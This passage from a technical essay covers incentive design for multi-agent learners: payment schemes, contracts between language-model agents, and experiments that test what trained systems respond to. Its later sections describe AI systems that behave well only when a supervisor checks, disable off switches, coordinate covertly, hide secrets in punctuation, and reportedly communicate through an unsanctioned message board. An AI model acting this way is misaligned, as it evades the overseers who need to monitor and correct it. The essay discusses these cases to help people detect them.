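The first factor is the effect of the incentives on agent *j*'s new policy, and the second is the effect of that policy on agent *i*'s reward. An ordinary learner with an extra "give a reward" action misses this connection because the benefit of giving a reward appears only in later episodes, after the recipient has learned from it.

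In the two-player Escape Room game, one agent has to lose 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can gain 10 by leaving through a door. The highest possible total is therefore 9. Over 20 runs, agents with incentive functions came close to 9, while ordinary learners ended up with a negative total. Learners with a "give a reward" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied greatly between runs.

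A simplified version shows a weakness of looking only one update ahead. Suppose the recipient pulls the lever with probability *x* and receives *r* for doing so. Its average reward is *x*(*r* − 1), so each update changes *x* by β(*r* − 1). The payer waits at the door and gets 10 if the recipient pulls the lever and −1 if not, or 11*x* − 1 on average. Raising *r* by 1 therefore increases the payer's next reward by 11β but adds *x* to its average payment. If β is 0.01, the payer will raise *r* only while *x* is below 0.11. Above that it cuts the payment, even though paying just over 1 for long enough would bring it almost 9 per episode. Yang and colleagues list as an open problem that the cost of payments can drive them to zero before their effect is measurable. They suggest looking several updates ahead.

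They also used a harder game, Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In five runs, one agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. But around episode 30,000 in one test, an agent that had consistently cleaned the river stopped for a while. Yang and colleagues explain that agents keep exploring, so they sometimes receive rewards for the wrong actions. After episode 40,000, the agent giving rewards also began to reward cleaning attempts that missed the waste. Its partner had probably stopped missing by then, so the rewarding agent no longer had examples of misses to learn from. Results from the Escape Room suggest that making agents explore more can keep the rewards accurate.

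Learned incentives can also let one agent take advantage of another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents with incentive functions learned to cooperate. When Yang and colleagues paired such an agent with an ordinary learner, the agent rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself. The learner was not making a mistake by cooperating, because the incentives counted towards its reward. But its owner might care only about the reward from the game, and agents in this system can't refuse incentives.

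### Steering learners to a chosen equilibrium

An outside mediator can offer payments without knowing exactly how the agents learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) assume only that the agents have little regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round tends to zero.

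For a game in which everyone moves once and simultaneously, the mediator first scales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and chooses a target equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In each round, it then pays an agent

- nothing, if the agent doesn't take its target action;
- α, if the agent and everyone else take their target actions;
- 1 + α, if the agent takes its target action but somebody else doesn't.

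The target action is then better by at least α whatever the others do. The mediator makes the large payment only when somebody deviates. Once everybody takes their target actions, they already have a reason to continue, so the small bonus α is enough. In the shared warehouse, with the original payoffs divided by 10 and saving space as the target, company A faces these totals:

| | B saves space | B goes for speed |
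|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 0.9 + α | 1.3 + α |
| A goes for speed | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The theorem says how much this costs. Suppose there are *n* agents and each has regret of at most R(T) after T rounds. Let ε = 4*n*R(T)/T and α = √ε. Once T is large enough for α to be at most 1, the average payment per round to each agent is at most 2√ε, and somebody deviates from the target in at most a share √ε of rounds. For two agents with R(T) = √T, the guarantees are:

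| Rounds | Share of rounds off target, at most | Average payment to each agent, at most | Total payment to each agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28% | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 8.9% | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 100 million | 2.8% | 0.057 | 5.7 million |

The average payment shrinks, but the total may keep growing.

Steering is harder when agents move in sequence and the mediator sees only what they actually do. In the job market, for instance, the mediator couldn't see how the firm would treat graduates if nobody went to university. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough for all such games. Steering is still possible if the cap can grow with the number of rounds, but the guarantees improve much more slowly. Halving the bound on the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times when the mediator sees whole policies.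 If the target equilibrium involves randomising, the mediator may also have to recommend actions to the agents, because payments alone can't always steer them there.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used CFR+, an algorithm from computer poker, as the learner. In most of the games they tried, payments of at most 8 per round brought the agents to the exact target in a finite number of rounds. They adjusted α during each run instead of using the value from the theorem, which they found too extreme for practical use.

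Agents that care about the long run could exploit this payment rule. Suppose α is 0.05 and the two companies take turns going for speed. In each round, the company that saves space gets 0.3 + 1.05 = 1.35 and the other gets 0.6, so each company averages 0.975 per round, compared with 0.95 if both always saved space. Taking turns also raises the mediator's average payment from 0.05 to 0.525 per company.

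The theorem excludes taking turns because a company that does so has regret: given what the other company does, it could average 1.15 by saving space every time. But companies that remember past rounds can keep taking turns by threatening to stop, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This works if each values the next round at least 0.875 times as much as the current one. A mediator who knows the payoffs can remove the incentive to take turns by paying 0.2 + α instead of 1 + α when the other company deviates. Saving space is still always better by at least α, and taking turns then yields only 0.575.

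### Bonuses for hidden effort

A designer may see the results of an agent's actions but not the actions themselves. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that this is usual when one language model delegates work to others. The supervising model can't see everything its subordinates read or how they reasoned, and their goals may differ from its own.

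They illustrate the problem with a gold mine. A good find is worth 2,000 and a bad one 500. Hard work costs the worker 10 and raises the chance of a good find from 1/3 to 2/3. On a fixed wage the worker doesn't bother, and the employer makes 1,000 on average. With a bonus of 100 for good finds, the worker makes the effort and the employer's profit rises to about 1,433. (The paper gives 100 as the smallest bonus that works. But a bonus of *w* makes hard work worth *w*/3 − 10 to the worker, so 30 is enough, and the employer would make 1,480.)

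A worker who knows these odds will work hard for any bonus above 30, but a learner has to discover from experience that hard work is better for them. With a bonus of 33, hard work is better by only 1 on average, while the payments have a standard deviation of about 16. The learner would need about 1,900 tries at each level of effort for the difference to reach two standard errors, compared with 64 tries at each level for a bonus of 60. The larger bonus lowers the employer's average profit only from 1,478 to 1,460, so it is probably worth paying while the worker learns.

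### Contracts between agents

Agents can also commit to paying each other, which needs no outside money. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator *t*. Cooperating then yields 2 instead of 3 − *t* against a cooperator, and *t* instead of 1 against a defector, so it is always better if *t* is above 1. Both players should be willing to sign, because they can expect 2 each instead of 1, and nobody has to pay if both cooperate.

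In early work on contracts between reinforcement learners, the agents could bargain over only one parameter of a fixed contract, such as *t*. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) cites Haupt and colleagues (2024) as an example. A 2023 extension to the video game Minecraft also worked only by changing the agents' rewards. Recent experiments concentrate on language models, which can negotiate the terms themselves.

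Such agents need some reason to cooperate. In 2025, *Corrupted by Reasoning* reported that language models trained to reason at length contributed less than other models in games about sharing the cost of a public good, across seven model families. Tewolde and colleagues tested six newer models in four dilemmas, each played only once, and all six defected every time, whether or not they reasoned at length.

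Tewolde and colleagues then compared four ways to change the game: repeating it with the same partner, showing each player its partner's history, letting players hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, and letting them sign contracts. In theory, each can support any outcome that all players prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In practice, contracts and mediation worked best, and repetition was much less effective when partners varied. The reasons given in the models' responses were mostly self-interested, so the contracts didn't depend on goodwill.

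The experimenters also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. In the original dilemmas this selection favours defectors, but with the four changes in place it increased cooperation. This simulation is the closest these experiments come to learning. No model's weights changed, so the experiments don't show whether a contract would remain effective while the agents were in training.

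Wyse and colleagues tested contracts that models negotiate for themselves. Two players cross a 4 × 4 board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing. On some boards, the red player can reach the goal with its own chips, but the blue player needs red chips.

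Suppose the red player can score 70 alone and the blue player needs one red chip to reach the goal. Giving up the chip would lower the red player's score by 5 points and let the blue player score 75. If the blue player promises to hand over 10 points after reaching the goal and keeps that promise, the red player ends up with 75 and the blue player with 65. Both do better than they would alone, but the red player has to give up the chip before receiving any points, so an unenforced promise may not be enough.

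The experimenters compared three kinds of contract. In one, a program transferred chips for the squares listed in the contract, and a player who couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero. In another, the players' conversation served as the contract, and a separate model judged before each move whether the agreement covered it. The third transferred points at the end of the game, as in the example above. Across 80 boards, with each of six models playing against a copy of itself, negotiated contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Without contracts, the models did poorly on boards where only one player needed help. The six models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the best current models.

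Models find it harder to write good contracts when the outcome depends heavily on chance. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) describes tests in which models negotiated agreements such as catering contracts. The models did well when there was little randomness, but in one highly random setting, only three of nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple negotiating rule did better than the models. If a bad contract is enforceable, it can lock an agent into the deal.

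Contracts can also help agents collude. If the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, the same penalty *t* would sustain their cartel. Whoever enforces the contracts therefore has to decide which ones to refuse, and needs a model that includes the customers to do so.

### When the payments stop

Some behaviour lasts only as long as the incentives for it do. In the simplified Escape Room, pulling the lever always reduces the recipient's reward by 1. If the incentives stop and the learning rate is 0.01, a recipient that always pulled the lever will stop pulling it completely within 100 updates. The agent giving the incentives has to keep giving them, as the one in Cleanup did.

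Payments that move agents from one equilibrium to another can be temporary. Once both warehouse companies save space, each gets 0.9 by continuing and 0.6 by switching, so neither has a reason to change when the payments end. Before offering temporary payments, a designer should therefore check that the desired behaviour is an equilibrium without the payments.

Even then, low regret doesn't guarantee success on a fixed budget. Zhang and colleagues describe a game with a good and a bad equilibrium, and learners whose regret never exceeds 2√T. If the mediator can spend at most B in total, these learners may play the bad equilibrium in all but B² + 2B rounds. With a budget of 10, that is all but 120 rounds, however long the game lasts. Zhang and colleagues constructed these learners for the proof, and real ones may be easier to steer.

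### Choosing an approach

The approaches differ in what they require of the designer:

| Approach | What the designer must know | What someone must observe | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding one agent | The causal graph, and an extra goal that fits the team's | The guided agent's progress towards the extra goal | The designer, to one agent |
| Learned payments | That the recipients learn by reinforcement | The recipients' observations, actions and rewards, or their parameters | The agents that benefit, possibly for ever |
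| Steering payments | The payoffs, the target equilibrium and a limit on regret | Every agent's actions, and ideally their whole policies | The mediator, with a falling average but a growing total |
| Contracts | Which contracts to enforce | Whatever triggers a payment | The agents, often only if somebody breaks the agreement |

The cost also depends on who owns the agents. A developer training its own team can add to an agent's reward for free, since the reward is only a number in the training program. But the agent may learn to pursue the extra reward at the expense of the task, so an advantage of guiding a single agent is that the other agents' rewards stay the same. A marketplace that hosts other people's agents usually can't change their rewards or see how they learn. It has to offer something their owners value, such as money or lower fees, or enforce contracts between the agents.

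## Testing whether a trained system meets the requirement

Causal graphs and equilibrium calculations describe agents that choose well, but a trained network may not choose well. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) derives graphical criteria for what an optimal agent responds to, but includes no experiments on AI systems. A designer who needs one agent's policy to be independent of another's therefore has to test the trained system as well as analyse the game.

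### Decision rules in a trained network

A network's weights are numbers that determine how likely each output is for a given input. A language model's input is the text in its limited context window. Rauba and colleagues treat a language-model agent as a learned decision rule that conditions on this text. Once a developer has fixed the weights, standing instructions and sampling settings, the system has a single decision rule. Everything else in the context, including earlier moves and descriptions of other agents, is an observation.

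Suppose the firm in the job market uses a language model for hiring, and the model reads a message saying that only lazy people now go to university. The model may start rejecting graduates, but its rule hasn't changed, because the rule already determined what it would do after reading that message. If the firm instead trains the model further on applicants from the new population, the training changes both the weights and the rule.

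Policy dependence concerns which rule an agent adopts. Training has already fixed a frozen network's rule, so an arrow from the workers' rule to the firm's rule describes how the training process would respond to different workers. If the system will learn about workers only by reading a message, the designer should draw that message as an object-level variable with an arrow into the hiring decision.

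### Three tests

An experimenter can look for dependence in three places:

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What a change in behaviour means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The other agent's policy during evaluation | The system's weights and instructions | The system responds to something it observes about the other agent |
| Briefing | The description of the other agent | The weights and the other agent's actual policy | The system responds to information about the other agent |
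| Retraining | The other agent's policy during training | The training method and the rest of the game | Training produces a different rule |

The swap test is easiest to interpret when the opponents don't adapt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes games in which every model faces the same 13 fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. No opponent changes its policy in response to the model it faces.

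In a repeated game, the experimenter should compare how the system acts with different partners after the same history. Suppose it cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 20% of the time after its partner defects. After the first round, it will cooperate 90% of the time with a partner that always cooperates and 20% of the time with one that always defects, although it follows the same rule with both. If the system sees nothing about its partner before it moves, its behaviour shouldn't depend on which partner it has. A difference would mean that information is reaching it through a channel missing from the graph.

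A swap test that finds no change in behaviour doesn't establish policy independence. Suppose the firm trains a hiring network while everyone goes to university, and the network learns to hire every graduate. The experimenter then swaps in a population where only lazy people go. The network's only input is whether an applicant has a degree, so it keeps hiring graduates, at a loss of 2 each. Its behaviour hasn't changed, but training on the new population would have taught it to reject graduates. The test is still useful to a designer who wants one rule that is never far from the best, because it measures how much the network loses against each population.

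*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) provides a possible design for the briefing test. Some models are told that they will face the same player throughout a 100-round game, and others that their opponent will change. To reduce framing effects, the prompts call the actions "blue" and "yellow" and don't name the game. But models with changing opponents also receive no history of a particular opponent's play, so either the description or the missing history could explain a difference. A cleaner test would change only the description. Finding no effect would also be ambiguous, because a system may not believe or understand the description.

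The retraining test comes closest to the theory. The experimenter trains several copies from the same starting point, some with one version of the other agent and some with another, then gives all of them the same inputs, which should be common in both kinds of training. As with the best-response test, a difference that appears only in situations that never arose in training may not reflect any incentive. For example, a network trained with a partner that always cooperates never encounters a defection, so its behaviour after one may be arbitrary. Usually only the developer can run this test, and it is expensive for a large model.

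### Recovering the graph by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a thermostat wouldn't adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues regard the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A frozen language model is a borderline case under this definition, because it may adapt when it reads that its actions now have different effects.

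A mouse on ice, standing in the middle of three squares, illustrates the method. It moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Trying to go right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns this from repeated trials, it will switch to going left. It will also switch if the ice instead becomes so slippery that the mouse usually moves the wrong way. The mouse's decision rule therefore depends on both where the cheese is likely to be and how slippery the ice is.

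To find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter can make its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it stands. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The full method has four steps:

1. Choose a variable to observe, fix all the others, and change one of them. If the distribution of the observed variable changes, draw an arrow to it from the one that changed.
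2. Repeat this for every pair of variables, including mechanisms, and for every setting of the rest.
3. Take each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V. Mark it if V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.
4. For each marked arrow, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by marked arrows belong to the same agent.

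Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. In particular, agents must choose well in every situation after every change and always break ties in the same way. The arrows between mechanisms then match those from the strategic reachability test.

The job market example has ten variables, including mechanisms. Even if each had only two possible values, observing each one under every setting of the other nine would take 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 experimental conditions. A designer with a single independence requirement can test fewer, because the retraining test checks only one arrow, at the payoffs the designer expects.

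One of their examples has an arrow that standard causal games rule out. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a content recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. But developers commonly train the click predictor on past user data. If users started reacting to content differently, the predictor would change, and so would the policy the recommender learned. This puts an arrow into the payoff's mechanism, which the usual graphical tests don't allow for. Anyone who trains a system on a learned reward should check for this indirect dependence.

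Another example is an actor-critic system, in which the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor picks the action with the best prediction. The actor responds to changes in what its actions do only through the critic. An experimenter who retrained the actor but froze the critic could therefore miss a dependence in the system as a whole.

The method makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. If a robot and a human share the same payoff, it labels them as one agent. If an agent's decision affects its own payoff only through another agent's response, it labels the decision as a chance variable. The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Measuring a decision rule exactly would take infinitely many games. Kenton and colleagues reason about known systems, so their examples don't show how well the method works on noisy data from a trained network.

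*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead looks for a way to read a system's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden environment that the system acts on, regardless of how the system came about. This approach could apply to a frozen system, but it requires the beliefs to update exactly as probability theory prescribes.

### Why the training algorithm matters

Two systems trained on the same game can depend on different things because their training algorithms account for different causal effects. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action may not be the one carried out, for example because a supervisor overrides it.

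Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. To calculate the second part, they need to assume something about the next action:

- Q-learning assumes that the next action will be the best one available.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent's own policy will choose it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened, after any override.
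- Evolution strategies make no such assumption. They try out variations of the whole policy and favour those that earn more in total.

In one experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The average rewards below are a new calculation from these numbers.

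| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete honestly | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would get 1.8. Q-learning does so badly because it attributes the −3 to "abort", the action that is executed when the supervisor steps in, and continues to value exploiting at 3. Empirical Sarsa makes the same mistake within the task, but it learns that entering reality tends to end badly. Evolution strategies use only the total reward, so they find the policy that behaves well when the supervisor is checking.

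If we treat the supervisor as another agent, the Q-learner's policy is independent of the supervisor's rule for overriding its actions, even though its best response depends on that rule. Langlois and Everitt prove this for Q-learning that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The independence comes from the learning algorithm rather than the game, so a developer who switched to an evolutionary method could lose it even if the causal graph stayed the same.

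Whether an agent ignores overrides also depends on what the training data record. If the data contain the action the agent intended instead of the one that happened, Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment and adapts to it. Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable either. In two other tasks, the algorithms that trained agents to leave an off switch alone also trained them to drink whisky that made their later actions erratic, while those that trained agents to avoid the whisky trained them to disable the switch. Everitt, Carey and colleagues conclude in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the choice of algorithm amounts to a set of causal assumptions, which determine the agent's incentives. The proofs cover simple versions of the algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, so developers of large networks need to test their own training method.

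### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose a system cooperates in 50% of episodes with one partner and 60% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

independent episodes with each partner. With only 50 each, the chance of detecting it is about 17%. A test that finds nothing would then be weak evidence of independence, because the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

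To show that any difference is small, the designer first has to choose a margin, such as 5 points. The experimenter then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above 5 points and one to rule out a difference below −5. If the system really cooperates half the time with both partners, an 80% chance of passing both tests requires

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,700

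episodes with each partner. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −5 and 5 points. A margin of 2 points would take about 10,700 episodes with each.

Rounds of the same game are not independent episodes. If the correlation between rounds is 0.5, a ten-round game provides only as much information as 1.8 independent rounds, so detecting the 10-point difference takes about 212 games with each partner, instead of the 39 that would be enough if rounds were independent.

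A retraining test needs enough training runs, and evaluating each network on more episodes doesn't make up for having too few. If the cooperation rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, showing that the average difference is within 5 points takes about 69 runs with each version of the other agent. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times in the simulation task, and each one reached the same policy every time. This makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of runs would end differently, but few developers could afford 100 runs of a large model.

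The experimenter must also choose which policies to try for the other agent. Deterministic policies are enough if the agent being tested calculates best responses exactly. However, a trained network might behave the same way with a partner that always cooperates as with one that always defects, but differently with one that alternates.

### How language models respond to changed payoffs and opponents

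Recent experiments show that language models can react strongly to changes that shouldn't affect their behavior. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The researchers multiplied every penalty by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the best responses and equilibria unchanged, so an agent that only minimized its penalties would behave the same way at every scale.

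| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

The models were also told that there would be exactly ten rounds. In any equilibrium of such a game, both players defect in every round, but none of the models came close to this. At the two smallest scales, all five cooperated more with the instruction "You are selfish" than with "You are cooperative". Han and colleagues don't know why, but mention that unfamiliar small numbers or differences in training could contribute. None of the five is among the strongest current models.

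These results suggest adding a control to the briefing test. If a new description of the other agent changes cooperation by 10 points, the experimenter should check whether an irrelevant change in the prompt does the same. A model may be reacting to the new words or numbers rather than to what they imply about the other agent.

The experiment also measured how much the models responded to their partners. Let *p*_CD be the probability of cooperating after the model itself cooperated and its partner defected, and define the other three cases similarly. The effect of the partner's last move is

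½[(*p*_CC − *p*_CD) + (*p*_DC − *p*_DD)],

which is 1 for a player that always copies its partner and 0 for one that ignores it. In all five models, this effect was smaller than the effect of the model's own last move. Qwen was even less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. Han and colleagues warn against using *p*_CD − *p*_DC to measure the response to the partner, because it mixes the two effects and can make a model that does reciprocate look as if it doesn't.

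Language models may also fail to respond to changes that should matter. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews studies in which the models cooperated at high rates regardless of the reward for cooperating or the chance that the game would continue. The chance of continuing strongly affects how much people cooperate, but it didn't affect GPT-4, which is now an old model. Other learning algorithms in the review responded to both factors, much as people do.

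Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) automate experiments of this kind in *Fig*. Their system takes a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and finds or writes games in which that behaviour could be useful. It can change the rules, the opponents or what the tested model reads. They used it to test five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, on six behaviours. The study excluded Claude models because they refused to take part.

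In one public goods game, they programmed the other players to contribute more after the tested model had made two high contributions. Attempts at deceptive signalling rose from 2 of 12 episodes to 8 of 12. Across the scenarios that had a matching unmodified game, the changes raised attempts at the target behaviour by 10.9 points on average, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 18.1. Results for individual behaviours show why finding no effect differs from showing that the effect is small:

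| Behaviour | Scenarios with controls | Change in attempts (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 10 | +16.0 | 2.0 to 32.0 | The changes increased it |
| Betrayal | 8 | +9.4 | −15.2 to 31.9 | Could be a large effect or none |
| Covert coordination | 7 | −0.2 | −4.3 to 3.8 | The average effect is probably below 5 points |

Even the result for covert coordination isn't evidence that models ignore opportunities to coordinate secretly. It averages only seven scenarios, so increases in some could cancel out decreases in others. Some of the modified games also included instructions not to act in secret, which may have discouraged the players from doing so. Because most scenarios combine several changes, the results don't show how much of any effect came from the opponents.

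Errors in judging transcripts can also affect the test result. On existing games, the automated judge agreed with human reviewers in 49 of 57 cases (86%). If its false positive and false negative rates were both 14%, a true difference of 6.5 points would be measured as 4.7, and the system could wrongly pass a test with a 5-point margin.

Gu and colleagues also tried to predict attempts from descriptions of the rules. On 16 new games, their best predictor had an average squared error of 0.197, compared with 0.214 for a baseline that used each behaviour's frequency in the earlier games. The 95% interval for the predictor's error runs from 0.150 to 0.246, which includes 0.214, so it may be no better than the baseline. For now, designers can't rely on such predictions in place of testing.

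### When a pass is misleading

Agents that share weights can pass the tests for the wrong reason. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma run on one network, which cooperates with probability *x*. With the earlier payoffs, each gets 2*x*² − *x* − 2 on average, which rises with *x* once *x* is above 1/4. An evolutionary search that starts above this point and makes small changes will therefore end with a network that always cooperates. This network may cooperate with every partner in a swap test. Retraining it with various fixed partners wouldn't reveal a dependence either, because it would learn to defect against all of them. But the network learned to cooperate only because its partner was a copy of itself. To detect this, the experimenter has to compare training with shared weights to training with separate weights. Sharing weights also means that an update to one agent changes the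 other, so the designer can't treat their decision rules as separate mechanisms.

A system may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In the simulation task, evolution strategies produced a policy that was honest in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, because this earned the most reward. Unrealistic opponents could reveal a test. When Gu and colleagues used fully scripted opponents, human reviewers judged only 13 of 30 episodes realistic, compared with 29 of 30 when a language model handled everything except the key moves. Testers can also take inputs from real use, but they can't rule out that the system can tell the difference.

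A system may pass because it hasn't yet learned to take advantage of the other agent. More training or a more capable model might then create the dependence, so developers should repeat the tests after each update. A system may also pass because it misunderstands the game. In one game in Gu and colleagues' study, a model mistook the number of players in a berth for its payoff and concluded that an ally had betrayed it. A model this confused may fail to respond to the other agent for reasons unrelated to its incentives. The experimenter should therefore include a change that ought to affect behaviour, such as payoffs that make cooperation pointless. If the system doesn't respond to that either, the test shows little about independence.

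Finally, agents may communicate through channels that the designer left out of the graph. In one of Gu and colleagues' games, a sender must not reveal a secret that has two possible values, and it may reply only "Received." or "Received!". It can still give the secret away through its choice of punctuation. Real systems can have such channels too. In August 2026, staff of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

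The experimenter can test a suspected channel by randomizing the secret and checking whether the messages vary with it. A swap test can also reveal unsuspected channels. If the system behaves reliably differently depending on which agent it faces, even though its known inputs are the same, some information is getting through. The test can only detect channels that the agents use during the test, so a designer who needs strong assurance should also restrict what the agents can share, such as files, network access and memory.
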